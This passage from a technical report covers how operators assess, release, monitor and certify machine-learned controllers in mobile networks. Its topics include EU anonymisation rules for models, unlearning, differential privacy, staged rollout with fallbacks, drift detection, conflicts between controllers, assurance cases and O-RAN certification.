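Data-protection law does not apply to anonymous information, so suppliers have a strong incentive to call their models anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, set out when a model counts as anonymous in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). If a model was trained on personal data, it must be very unlikely that anyone could extract any person's training data directly from the model, or that queries would produce that data, intentionally or not. The assessment has to consider all the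 means that the supplier or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

Because the condition covers every person, a good average result is not enough. True positives are measured at a low false-positive rate for the same reason. The EDPB also treats a passed test as evidence of resistance only to the attacks tried. It expects documentation of the training method, the tests and their results, and accepts that a model available only to a company's staff may need less testing than a public one. An operator that buys a model containing personal data should make its own appropriate check that the supplier did not develop it unlawfully.

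In July 2026 the EDPB adopted a draft of *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which would replace a 2014 opinion, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The consultation runs until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Data passes the draft's test if it contains no unique record of an individual, nobody can link it to other records of the same person, and nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference about someone from it. Data that fails one of these criteria needs further analysis, but is not automatically considered personal.

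Inference matters most for a model because models seldom contain separate records. Where nobody can trace how an inference arose, the EDPB suggests producing the data with and without the person's records and comparing what can be inferred from each version. Testing with shadow models involves nearly the same comparison. If the inference works equally well with or without the person's records, it comes from knowledge about people in general. For example, a model may predict that a new subscriber will go home at six because most people do.

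Following a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, the draft also accepts that the same data can be personal for one party and anonymous for another. A test house cannot rely on this if it works on an operator's instructions, because the operator's ability to identify people then determines whether the data is personal for both. A contract that forbids re-identification does not by itself make data anonymous. The law may still change. *EDPB Draft Guidelines on Anonymization and AI Web Scraping Spotlight Re-Identification Risks* (2026), from the compliance vendor Captain Compliance, reports that EU institutions were still negotiating reforms to core concepts of the General Data Protection Regulation.

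### Deletion requests and the cost of protection

If a model is not anonymous, a subscriber's erasure request may cover it. An engineer cannot simply subtract that subscriber's contribution, even with a complete training log. Each training step starts from the weights that earlier steps produced, so one person's records affect every later step, including those that used other people's data.

An operator that retrains its model every month can handle that month's deletion requests together by leaving those subscribers' records out of the next version. For larger models, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) proposed a method that needs less retraining in *Machine Unlearning*. The supplier divides the data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers, so a deletion requires retraining only one of the 20 models. Each model is trained on less data,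 which can reduce accuracy.

If the supplier uses approximate unlearning instead, the assessor can check it by running the membership test on people whose data the supplier claims to have removed. If the unlearning worked, a test set to a false-positive rate of 1% should flag about 1% of them. A rate of 8% would show that traces remain, but a rate of 1% would not prove that they are gone, because a stronger test might still find them. The supplier must also replace every copy of the old model, including those already running in base stations.

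Differentially private training reduces what a model can reveal about a subscriber by limiting how far any one person's records can move the weights and adding random noise. This lowers accuracy. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, Chu and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network to read handwritten digits. It was 98.3% accurate without protection, 97% at ε = 8 and 95% at ε = 2, where a smaller ε means a stronger privacy guarantee. The error rate at ε = 2 was roughly three times the rate without protection.

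The loss for a network model will be different, and the assessor should measure it separately for each type of cell. Noise that hides one person also hides patterns that only a few people produce, so a rural cell with 30 regular users will probably lose more accuracy than one in a city centre. If the protected model falls below the operator's minimum accuracy in rural cells, collecting data from more of them is better than raising ε, because the same amount of noise then reduces accuracy less.

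## Releasing, monitoring and overriding the system in operation

A component that passes every laboratory test can still fail when first deployed in a live cell, because nobody has tested it with that cell's traffic, software and neighbouring cells. The operator can limit the damage by giving the component control in stages and keeping a simpler method ready to take over.

### Shadow operation, a few cells, then the rest

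In shadow operation, the learned allocator receives live inputs and makes decisions, but the existing allocator still controls the network. The operator logs both sets of decisions. This exposes faults that laboratory tests can easily miss, such as measurements that arrive late or a counter in the wrong units. It also shows how often the learned allocator would have broken one of its required properties. An allocator that makes one decision every 100 milliseconds gives the operator about 12 million decisions to check from two weeks in a single cell.

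Shadow operation cannot show how the new allocator would have affected the queues, because they respond to the old allocator, as in a replayed log. To measure that effect, the operator has to give the new allocator control of a few cells and leave similar cells under the old one for comparison.

Suppose that after the switch, the share of hours in which the pilot cells breach the service-level agreement falls from 2.0% to 1.6%. If the share in the comparison cells falls from 2.0% to 1.3% over the same weeks, perhaps because of a school holiday, the new allocator has probably made things worse. The comparison cells should not border the pilot cells, because an allocator that uses more spectrum in one cell can cause interference in neighbouring cells.

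Automatic rollback restores the previous version when a chosen measurement crosses a limit, without waiting for a person. The operator has to keep the old model together with its settings and the code that prepares its inputs, because an old model with new scaling code is an untested combination. Belter and Głąbowski add that some network changes, such as moving a running service, may not be directly reversible and may need a compensating action prepared in advance.

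The criteria below are examples for the slice allocator. An operator should fix its own before the first step.

| Step | In control | Criterion for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation, two weeks | Existing allocator | No forbidden allocations; 99.99% of decisions on time; engineers have explained the 100 largest disagreements |
| Ten cells, four weeks | Learned allocator, with fallback | No more breaches than in comparison cells; one crowded event; one deliberate rollback that worked |
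| A tenth of the network, four weeks | Learned allocator, with fallback | The same comparison holds for each type of cell; engineers have explained every automatic rollback |
| Whole network | Learned allocator, with fallback | None; the rollback limits stay active |

A pilot without failures is weak evidence about rare failures. Ten cells running for four weeks produce 6,720 hours of operation. If no failure occurs, this supports at best a claim that fewer than one hour in about 2,200 would contain one. Neighbouring hours resemble each other, so the justified claim is weaker still.

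### An outage in the code around a model

Cloudflare runs a network that delivers and protects traffic for many websites. On 18 November 2025 it had its worst outage since 2019, which it described in a post-mortem published the same day (Cloudflare, 2025). One of the company's machine-learning models scores each web request for signs that it came from an automated program, or bot. The model needs a file that lists its features, which are the traits of a request that it uses to compute the score. Cloudflare's software rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to every machine in the network.

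At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database, and the query that built the file began to return duplicate rows. The code that loaded the file could hold 200 features, far more than the roughly 60 in use. When a file exceeded that limit, the code stopped with an unhandled error, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. According to the post-mortem, the file had doubled in size. Doubling alone would not take 60 features past 200, so the published figures don't fully explain the growth.

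The model's learned behaviour played no part in the failure. An ordinary test with an oversized file would have found the fault, but accuracy tests, proofs about the model's weights and adversarial testing would not. Machines running an older version of the software kept serving traffic but scored every request as zero, so customers who blocked bots may have turned away many genuine visitors. A monitor that counts only error messages would not detect this failure.

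An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but Cloudflare did not send out a correct file until about 14:30. Staff first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again. This happened because only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so the file generated every five minutes could be good or bad. Software that returned to the last working file after a failed load would have recovered without staff having to find the cause first.

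Cloudflare already released new software in stages, starting with its own employees, but it sent configuration changes everywhere within seconds. In *Code Orange: Fail Small is complete*, Cloudflare (2026) reports that it now releases most internal configuration changes gradually too, with automatic rollback. If a machine cannot read a new bot file, it keeps the old one or, if it has none, lets traffic through without the check.

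An operator has to choose how the system should respond when each component fails. If a slice allocator stops, the network can keep using the last allocation for a few seconds, but letting traffic past a failed intrusion detector could be worse than blocking it.

People also need a way to override the system without relying on it. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own products, so a large outage can lock out the engineers who need to fix it. The company built backup access for 18 key services and rehearsed using it with more than 200 staff in April 2026. In a mobile network, the command that disables an xApp should likewise not have to pass through the controller that hosts it.

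These measures reduce the risk of an outage but do not remove it. Cloudflare (2026) describes another outage, on 20 February 2026, that began with a change made under the same repair programme. The change was meant to replace a risky manual process with an automated one.

### Fallbacks and shields

The Simplex architecture, which comes from safety-critical control systems, pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler one that engineers can verify. A monitor switches to the simpler controller before the system becomes unsafe. Belter and Głąbowski describe a later version in which the high-performance controller is a neural network.

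The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Suppose a slice's queue must never exceed 100 megabits, can grow by at most 4 megabits per decision, and will keep growing for three decisions before the fallback takes effect. The monitor must then switch when the queue reaches

100 − 3 × 4 = 88 megabits.

If these figures are right and the fallback can stop the growth, the queue stays within its limit whatever the learned allocator does. The assessor can establish this without the allocator's weights. But if a sudden crowd makes the queue grow by 6 megabits per decision, it can reach 106 megabits before the fallback acts.

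A shield checks each action the learned allocator proposes and replaces any that are forbidden, but otherwise leaves the allocator in control. The minimum-allocation rule outside the model is an example. A simple shield checks only the present decision, so it can miss actions that are harmless now but lead to a state with no good options. Ruling those out requires a model of how the network will respond.

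| Safeguard | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex monitor with fallback | The system stays within a chosen limit | Accurate and timely measurements; correct worst-case growth; a fallback that is safe from any state in which it takes over |
| Shield | No forbidden action reaches the network | A correct list of forbidden actions; accurate measurements; at least one permitted action in every state |
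| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | Nothing about any single decision | The component does badly on unfamiliar inputs, and the fallback does better |

False reports from phones can defeat all three, because the safeguards usually rely on the same measurements as the allocator.

### Switching when inputs look unfamiliar

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this kind of detector on Pensieve, the learned video-streaming controller, with a simple fallback rule that picks the bitrate from the amount of video in the buffer. They trained Pensieve separately on each of six sets of network conditions, two recorded in mobile networks and four artificial. Pensieve always beat the rule when the test conditions matched the training conditions, but otherwise it usually did worse than the rule, and sometimes worse than choosing bitrates at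 random.

Rotman and colleagues then compared three warning signals:

- **Unfamiliar inputs.** A detector trained on normal conditions examines the average and spread of recent throughput. After three unfamiliar samples in a row, the system switches to the simple rule.
- **Disagreement about actions.** Five copies of Pensieve, trained from different random starting points, choose bitrates for the same input. The system switches when their disagreement becomes too unstable.
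- **Disagreement about prospects.** Five networks predict how well the video will play from now on, and the system applies a similar test to their predictions.

Rotman and colleagues set the thresholds so that all three protected versions performed equally well in familiar conditions, better than the simple rule but worse than unprotected Pensieve. Across the 30 mismatched pairs of training and test conditions, every protected version improved on Pensieve's average, median and worst results. The input detector had the best average and the best worst case. Disagreement about actions was the least reliable signal, and its average result was still worse than random choice. The researchers suspect that copies trained on the same data can learn different but equally good policies, so disagreement between them doesn't necessarily indicate a problem.

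The best signal is also the most practical for an outside assessor. Its detector took under eight seconds to train and about half a millisecond per decision, whereas each extra copy of Pensieve took about eight hours to train. Rotman and colleagues trained the detector on Pensieve's training data. An operator often cannot get that data, but can instead use inputs recorded during acceptance tests and shadow operation. The detector will then flag conditions that the operator's own evidence does not cover.

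A fallback can also hide a weakness. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (2022), a video controller learned while serving a stream, and a simple rule took over whenever the buffer ran low. The rule avoided interruptions, but the controller did not learn how to handle a low buffer. Likewise, if the fallback handles every overload during a pilot, operators cannot tell from months of good service how the learned allocator would handle one.

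In radio networks, the 3GPP standards include a similar switch for channel prediction. Huang, Wen and Li (2025), in *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN*, describe three ways to monitor a predictor in a phone. The phone can send a one-bit warning after its accuracy score stays below a threshold for several checks in a row, or it can send the score itself. It can also send both the prediction and the measured channel, so that the base station can calculate the score. This last method uses the most radio capacity, but the operator does not have to trust the phone's calculation. After a warning, the network can adjust the model, return to an earlier one or go back to conventional reports.

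### What false alarms cost

Even a low false-alarm rate can cause frequent fallbacks when a monitor checks every decision. An allocator that decides every 100 milliseconds makes 864,000 decisions a day, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% causes 864 needless fallbacks per cell per day, or one every 100 seconds. If each fallback lasts ten seconds, the cell can spend up to 2.4 hours a day under the simpler method. The operator would then lose up to a tenth of the learned allocator's benefit, and the frequent switching could also disturb users.

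Real failures would be hard to find among these alarms. Suppose the allocator makes one bad decision in every 100,000, or about nine a day, and the monitor catches 90% of them. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would then be real, and engineers would soon stop investigating.

Odd measurements tend to persist, so waiting for three alarms in a row, as Rotman and colleagues did, prevents fewer needless fallbacks than it would if false alarms were independent. With independent false alarms, three in a row would occur about once every three years in each cell. If each false alarm instead has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the 864 daily false alarms form about 432 runs, and a quarter of those reach three, causing 108 needless fallbacks a day. Waiting also delays the response to real failures by 200 milliseconds.

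A better starting point is the number of needless fallbacks the operator can tolerate. One per cell per day is a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 864,000 decisions. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, the monitor must process about 2.6 million ordinary decisions without a false alarm, which takes three days in one cell if the decisions are independent. They are not independent, so the operator should run the monitor in many cells throughout shadow operation.

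### Drift after release

A monitor that checks decisions one at a time can miss a gradual change in the network. Huang and colleagues describe a management function that compares current data with the training data and also tracks the model's performance. Comparing the data can detect a rise in demand from new housing, because demand is one of the model's inputs. Tracking performance is still necessary because a popular new video application may need more capacity at the same signal quality and reported demand, a change that would appear only in the rate of service-level breaches.

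Drift can raise the failure rate even if the model stays the same. Suppose the allocator fails once in 100,000 decisions at normal load and once in 1,000 at heavy load. If heavy load rises from 2% of decisions to 6%, the overall failure rate goes from about 3 to about 7 in 100,000. The operator can calculate this from the acceptance results without a new test if those results give a separate failure rate for each load.

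Statistical tests for drift can easily be too sensitive. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With 864,000 values on each side, a gap of only 0.2 percentage points is statistically significant, and a gap that large is almost certain to appear between a Monday and a Tuesday. The alarm threshold should therefore depend on how large a change would affect the service. The operator should also keep comparing new data with the data from acceptance, because slow drift will not raise an alarm if the baseline is updated every week.

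A proof that covers every input in the operating range remains valid when the mix of inputs drifts within that range. Estimated failure rates and conformal margins depend on how often each condition occurs, so this drift invalidates them.

### Updating models on devices already sold

Nokia's *Robust conformance testing framework is a must for AI-native cellular systems* points out that a phone may pass its conformance tests with one model and later run another. Nokia does not expect a model to last as long as the device. It considers it almost impossible to test every update thoroughly before release, and suggests checks on the device that allow only verified models to run.

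Updates may become frequent because, as Huang and colleagues show, an update can adjust just a few added layers of a model and occupy only a few kilobytes. The file size does not indicate how much the model's behaviour will change. The network may not even be notified that a model has changed. Under one 3GPP approach, the phone reports the model's identity and version, but under the other it reports only which functions it supports. An operator that wants to link a fall in performance to an update should ask for the version.

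What needs retesting depends on what has changed:

| Change | Repeat | Earlier evidence that still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, including small updates | Performance tests, proofs, saved failures and attacks, privacy tests if the training data changed | Tests of the shield and the fallback on their own |
| Code that prepares the inputs | Comparison of live decisions with the verified model; performance tests | Proofs about the model file, for the inputs it receives |
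| Data or settings file | Checks of size, format and range; loading tests; a staged release | Results that do not depend on the file's contents |
| Monitor or fallback | False-alarm rate, switching time and recovery | Tests of the learned component alone |

A phone could run each new model on stored examples before activating it, but a supplier who knows the examples can train the model to pass. The operator can add an independent check by staging the release by phone instead of by cell. It activates the update on a small share of phones of one type and compares their throughput with that of similar phones on the old version.

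### When two acceptable decisions conflict

Every controller in a network can pass all these checks, and the network can still fail because of how the controllers interact. For example, a cell might have two carriers (frequency channels) that can each deliver 100 Mbit/s, and a demand of 70 Mbit/s. An energy-saving application is allowed to switch off one carrier whenever demand is below 80 Mbit/s, so it does. At the same moment, a throughput application finds 130 Mbit/s of spare capacity in the cell and moves 40 Mbit/s of traffic there from a crowded neighbouring cell. Each decision is acceptable on its own, but together they put 110 Mbit/s of demand on a carrier that can deliver only 100.

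The conflict can also repeat. The energy application switches the carrier back on, the throughput application moves the users away because the cell is congested, and demand drops below 80 again.

Two applications that order different values for the same setting are in direct conflict, which software can detect by comparing their commands. The conflict is indirect if, for example, one application changes a carrier to save energy while the other moves users, and together they cause an overload. According to Belter and Głąbowski, existing methods in Open RAN rely mostly on rules, and either suppress one of the actions or restore the earlier configuration after performance falls. A rule that always favours throughput would prevent the overload, but it would also block harmless energy savings. Methods that restore the configuration act only after users have had poor service.

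Belter and Głąbowski's 2026 proposal is to store each decision with the assumptions and dependencies behind it:

decision = (action, assumptions, dependencies)

In the example, the energy application decides to switch off the carrier, assuming that demand will stay below 80 Mbit/s and that no other application needs the carrier. The decision also depends on how traffic moves between cells. When the throughput application proposes to add 40 Mbit/s, a separate assurance layer rechecks the energy decision. Expected demand is now 110 Mbit/s, so the decision is no longer valid, although it was correct at the time. The layer can modify, delay or reject the action, or reverse it if it has already taken effect. Here it might reduce the carrier's power and keep it available.

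A learned controller does not output its assumptions, so the assurance layer has to assemble them from the operator's rules, a record of conditions at the time of the decision, explanations of the model's output and past results. Where little is known, Belter and Głąbowski would treat a decision as valid only while the relevant conditions stay the same. In a radio network those conditions change constantly, so the layer could invalidate almost every decision unless its tolerances are chosen carefully.

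The layer also has little time for its checks. In a 100-millisecond control loop, if the application needs 40 milliseconds to decide and the network needs 30 to apply the change, the layer has 30 left. Twenty controllers form 190 pairs that could conflict, though a map of shared resources would let the layer skip most of them. If time runs out, the proposed default is to reject the lower-priority action and let the other proceed. In the example, this is unsafe if the carrier is already off, because the throughput application would then move users into a cell without room for them.

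The published proposal includes no experimental evaluation. Belter and Głąbowski call their model initial and leave its delay and behaviour at scale to later experiments. In the meantime, an operator can prevent this particular conflict with ordinary rules. The throughput application can check planned carrier changes before it moves users, and a minimum time between switches can stop the cycle.

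## Judging the evidence and deciding whether to accept the system

By the end of a pilot, an operator has test reports, proofs, attack results and weeks of logs. The number of passes is not enough to decide whether to accept the allocator, because several passes can depend on the same mistaken assumption. Safety engineers address this by writing an assurance case, an argument that links each piece of evidence to the claim it supports.

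### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

The top-level claim has to be specific enough to be shown false, so "the allocator is reliable" is too vague. The argument breaks the claim into smaller ones and explains why these together are enough to establish it. Each of the smallest claims rests on evidence, such as a test result or a proof.

Doubts, which safety engineers call defeaters, are specific reasons why the case could fail. Some contradict a claim directly, as when a log shows the allocator giving a slice too few resources. Others concern the evidence, such as a broken counter on the test bench. Doubts about the argument are the easiest to overlook. For example, every test result may be correct but come from last month's version of the model. The assessor can answer a doubt with more evidence, or narrow the claim until the doubt no longer applies. Any doubt that remains goes into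 the case with the name of the person who accepted it.

People who prepare an assurance case usually want it to succeed, which is a good reason to make them write down any doubts about it. A British Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. A network operator could easily make the same mistake after a successful trial.

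### A case for the slice allocator

Suppose the operator wants to support the claim that version 4.2 of the allocator, with its shield and fallback, can control spectrum in all the operator's cells for slices without emergency traffic. The claim applies until somebody changes the weights or the code around them. A serious failure here means a slice gets no blocks for ten seconds while free blocks are available. The results in the table are invented for illustration.

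| Smaller claim | Evidence (illustrative) | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The live version is the tested one | File hashes match | The code around the model may differ |
| It does no worse than the existing allocator | On the test bench, breaches in 1.2% of hours, against 1.5% for the rules | Live traffic may be harder |
| Fewer than 1 hour in 1,000 has a serious failure | 2,995 simulated hours without one | All the traffic came from one city |
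| Its rare bad cases are tolerable | A search found 18 of 20 planted faults, and a worst throughput loss of 12% against the rules | Real faults may not resemble the planted ones |
| A slightly weaker signal never costs a slice 16 or more blocks | An engine proved all 105 queries safe | The proof covers 80% of each input's range |
| Dishonest phones gain little | Five false reporters gained at most two blocks | An attacker may control more phones |
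| The model reveals little about subscribers | A membership test identified 1.2% of members at 1% false positives | A stronger test may identify more |
| The fallback takes over in time | 300 of 300 forced switches took under 300 milliseconds | The monitor uses the same measurements as the allocator |

The argument is that the matching hashes show the test results apply to the live system. The bench tests and simulated hours cover ordinary operation, the search and the proof cover rare conditions, and the attack and privacy tests cover attackers. The fallback limits the damage from anything the checks missed.

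*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) describes a real slicing controller that uses the first check. When the control software loads the decision module, it compares the module's hash with that of the version selected offline. The adapter that supplies measurements and delivers commands is specific to each platform, so a matching hash does not resolve the doubt about the surrounding code.

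### Where the case breaks

The proof leaves out the top and bottom tenth of each input's range. Across 19 inputs, it covers 0.8¹⁹, or about 1.4%, of the volume of possible inputs. Live traffic does not spread evenly over that volume, so the operator needs to check the shadow logs for the share of decisions the proof covers. Suppose all 19 inputs were within the proved range in 97% of decisions. At ten decisions a second, the other 3% come to about 26,000 decisions per cell per day, and many of them will fall in the evening peak, when inputs are most extreme.

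A few lines of code can pass every out-of-range input to the fallback, so that the proof covers every decision the learned allocator makes. But the operator then loses the allocator in the busiest periods, when it might be most useful. The switch can also cause the kind of sudden fall in allocation that the proof was meant to rule out, because the allocator may assign 20 blocks for an input just inside the range and the fallback 3 for an input just outside it. Limiting how far an allocation can fall in one decision would prevent this, provided the cell has enough blocks.

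The test traffic from one city causes a different problem. If 40% of the operator's cells are elsewhere, the simulated hours support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for the 60% in the city and no figure for the others. The highest overall rate consistent with this evidence is 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 100%, or about 40%. Nobody expects a rate that high, but that expectation comes from engineers' judgement, not from the test. The operator can start in the city and test the system on traffic from other areas before extending the rollout. It does not need to repeat the proof, which covers every input in its range wherever the traffic comes from.

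The bench comparison, the simulated hours and the search may also share a simulator. If that simulator drains queues too quickly, all three results will be too favourable, so their agreement adds little confidence. Comparing pilot cells with similar cells under the old allocator is a better check because it does not use the simulator.

Finally, the argument depends on the assumption that an allocator that works well alone also works well alongside other controllers. Belter and Głąbowski give good reason to doubt this, so the operator should test the allocator together with the energy-saving application before relying on it. Until then, the evidence supports a pilot in one city, within the proved range, with the energy-saving application switched off in the pilot cells.

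### Who can judge

The supplier knows the allocator best and gains most from a favourable verdict, so its results are most useful when others can repeat them. Under the AI Act, even the provider of a high-risk system for critical infrastructure assesses its own compliance. Lu and colleagues recommend that researchers compare a learned controller with a rule-based method, a conventional optimiser and standard learning methods, and report results from several random seeds instead of just the best run. An operator can ask a supplier to do the same.

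The operator has the live traffic and must answer to customers for an outage, but it also wants the savings the allocator promises. An independent laboratory has less interest in the outcome, though the supplier may be paying its fees, and it can examine only what it is given access to under the contract. A regulator may have legal powers to demand more access, but it cannot examine every retrained model on every network. The final decision to switch the allocator on therefore belongs with the operator, who can use the others' findings as evidence.

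Operators can also set the requirements for a badge that another organisation awards. Deutsche Telekom, for example, supplied test requirements for a badge that the Telecom Infra Project, an industry group, awarded to an rApp from AirHop Communications. The rApp chooses the identifiers that phones use to tell neighbouring cells apart.

An application store could do some of the checking. The framework in *The xApp Store* (2025) runs each xApp on a test controller with a simulated 5G network and compares its behaviour with the description in its manifest, a file that accompanies the application. This can expose an xApp that does something undeclared, but not one whose declared behaviour is harmful. The framework supports only one of the four controller platforms its developers considered, because the xApps they had would not run on the others.

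### Open RAN's test centres, certificates and PlugFests

The O-RAN Alliance approves Open Testing and Integration Centres, or OTICs, which test products from different suppliers. O-RAN ALLIANCE's *Overview of Open Testing and Integration Centre (OTIC) and O-RAN Certification* (2023) lists 11 of them. By 2026 there were 21, according to Chih-Lin I, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligence as a Founding Principle*. The centres can issue three awards:

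| Award | What the tests check |
|---|---|
| Certificate | One product's interface follows the O-RAN specification |
| Interoperability badge | Two products work together over a particular interface |
| End-to-end badge | A complete system or subsystem meets minimum requirements for functions and security |

O-RAN ALLIANCE (2024) counted 23 certified solutions from 16 companies by April 2024. The 2023 list of available awards covered radio units, base-station software and the connections between them, but not RICs, xApps or rApps, so a buyer should check whether the programme has since added awards for them.

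Even a certified product may not be ready for a live network, and the O-RAN ALLIANCE warns operators not to substitute certificates or badges for their own tests. It also requires a testing centre to give its reports to member operators who ask for them. Those operators should ask, because the public catalogue contains only basic information. Under the O-RAN ALLIANCE's *O-RAN Certification and Badging Program*, anyone else needs the consent of the centre and all the vendors involved, so a regulator without separate legal powers might not get the reports at all.

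PlugFests are sessions where suppliers connect their products and test them together. O-RAN ALLIANCE's *O-RAN Global PlugFest Spring 2026* (2026) reports that 31 companies and institutions took part at nine laboratories between February and May, and that several laboratories worked on AI for network performance and energy saving. A successful session shows that the products can work together, possibly after engineers have adjusted them on the spot. This is weaker evidence for acceptance than a test of a fixed version against criteria chosen beforehand.

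Some OTICs are professional testing houses, which test products against adopted specifications. Others are university-led, and Chih-Lin I and colleagues want these to test mechanisms while their requirements can still change. For example, several centres could run the same radio controller on different processors to see when it misses its deadline and how the base station responds. A working group could then use the results to specify the timing limit and the fallback.

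Certification is useful only if different centres reach the same verdict. A Singapore university and Japan's OTIC obtained consistent results when they tested the fronthaul interface of the same model of radio unit. To repeat a test of the slice allocator, two centres would also need the same weights and traffic. A certificate would have to identify those weights, because operators need to know which model version is running after an update or rollback.

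### A proposed certificate for learned controllers

In their 2026 survey, Lu and colleagues propose a certification profile for controllers trained by deep reinforcement learning, which includes the slice allocator. It has three levels:

| Level | Question for the allocator | Example of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance | Does it use the standard interfaces correctly? | Records of the messages exchanged |
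| Interoperability and integration | Does it work on other suppliers' platforms, and can the operator update, roll back and remove it? | Tests on several platforms; rollback tests |
| Intelligence assurance | Are its decisions safe, timely and robust, and does it coexist with other xApps? | Delays under load; stress tests; fallback logs; tests with several controllers |

The third level is new. Lu and colleagues point out that a controller can follow an interface exactly and still make unstable decisions in unfamiliar traffic, or achieve good average throughput while breaking the agreement for one slice. They found no existing O-RAN profile that covers these problems for learned controllers.

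The proposal would give test centres a useful common checklist, but it does not yet define what counts as a pass. For example, it includes tests with traffic bursts but does not specify the size of the bursts or the number of trials, so two centres could follow it and reach opposite verdicts on the same system. Each operator would still have to supply properties, an operating range and limits from its own assurance case.

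Lu and colleagues also want suppliers to provide a standard description of each controller, covering the inputs it needs, the actions it can take, its safety limits, time budget and fallback, and the functions on which it might conflict with other controllers. A test centre can check most of this information on the finished product. The description would also cover the model's origin and training data, which the centre cannot verify without evidence from the supplier's development process.

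### Is evidence from the finished product enough?

Supporters of product evidence argue that users experience the allocator's decisions, not its training records. Amir and colleagues' 16 cart-balancing models support this view, because their development records would have been almost identical and only a comparison of the finished models separated the good from the bad. Product evidence also lets an operator compare suppliers that use different training methods, because their allocators can run on the same test bench.

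This is a strong argument against accepting a model because its supplier followed a good process, but it does not show that testing the product is enough. Jiang and colleagues argue that even a checker that compares every decision with the 3GPP specification can pass a model that relies on a shortcut. They propose auditing a language model's internal features, which is a deeper form of product evidence. This audit does not work on the slice allocator, but a proof can partly replace it. If a property is proved for every input in a range, it holds there whichever shortcut the allocator uses.

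Safety engineers ask for development records, data records and independent review as well as test results, because nobody can run the billions of failure-free hours needed to demonstrate the strictest failure rates. A simplified example with invented figures shows what a review could add. Suppose a fault is either absent or causes a failure once every 1,000 hours on average. An assessor with no other information gives the fault a 50% chance of being present. After 1,000 hours without a failure, that chance falls to 27%. If an independent review justifies starting at 10%, the same test reduces it to 4%. Without the review, reaching 4% would take about 2,200 more failure-free hours, or three months of continuous testing.

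For a fault that causes one failure in a billion hours, the same review would replace about 2.2 billion hours of testing. Safety engineers value such reviews because that much testing is impractical, but for the same reason no test could show whether the reviewers' 10% estimate was right. Reviewers of hand-written code can base their estimate on the logic they have read. Reviewers of the allocator have 2,686 fitted numbers and records of the data, and those records show what the model could have learned without establishing what it did learn. The safety engineers are right that testing cannot provide evidence about the rarest failures, but a learned component's development records cannot provide it either.

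Process evidence is more useful for deciding what to test. If the data records contain no rural cells, the assessor knows to test those first. The ISO/IEC draft on verification and validation similarly suggests using the results of other analyses to generate further test cases. Some questions need process evidence at every level of risk. Tests of the finished allocator cannot show whether the supplier obtained its training data lawfully, and they cannot put an upper limit on the privacy loss.

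For a component whose mistakes are minor and reversible, the stronger case is for product evidence, even if the assessor has only inputs and outputs. Testing can measure the relevant failure rates, and the fallback limits the damage. When a failure could cut off a region or a network slice used by ambulances, the assessor should still rely mainly on product evidence if the model file is available. Without the file, the assessor cannot prove anything about untested inputs, so hard limits outside the model and an independent review become much more important.

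If a failure could kill someone, the safety engineers are right to demand more than tests. The operator needs a separate, conventional safeguard whose logic reviewers can read, such as the temperature cut-out in a data centre. More paperwork about the learned component is not enough. If the supplier will not allow such a safeguard, the operator should reject the system.

### The least evidence to ask for

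The table is the author's synthesis, not a requirement from any standard. Each cell adds to the cells above it and to its left. If the supplier trained the model on subscriber records, the assessor should also ask for a membership test and evidence that the supplier used the records lawfully, whatever the consequence of failure. Access to activations allows an extra monitor on the running system but does not replace anything in the table. Language-model agents are too large for proofs, so a network verifier should check every configuration change it can model, and the other changes should be tested in a simulated network.

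| Consequence of failure | Inputs and outputs only | Model file as well | Development records as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor and reversible, such as slower video in a few cells | Comparison with the existing method on the operator's own traffic; a tested fallback; a staged release | Hash check of the live version | Extra tests where the training data was thin |
| Serious loss of service, such as a region offline or an ambulance slice without capacity | Failure-rate test with a target set beforehand; search with planted faults; attack tests; hard limits outside the model; independent review of the case | Proofs of the main properties, with a check that sends out-of-range inputs to the fallback | Independent review of data coverage, access to the training data and retraining |
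| Danger to life or major physical damage | A separate conventional safeguard, assessed under a functional-safety standard; otherwise reject | Proof that the model's outputs stay within the limits for which engineers designed the safeguard | Independent safety assessment of the whole system, including how often the model will make the safeguard act |
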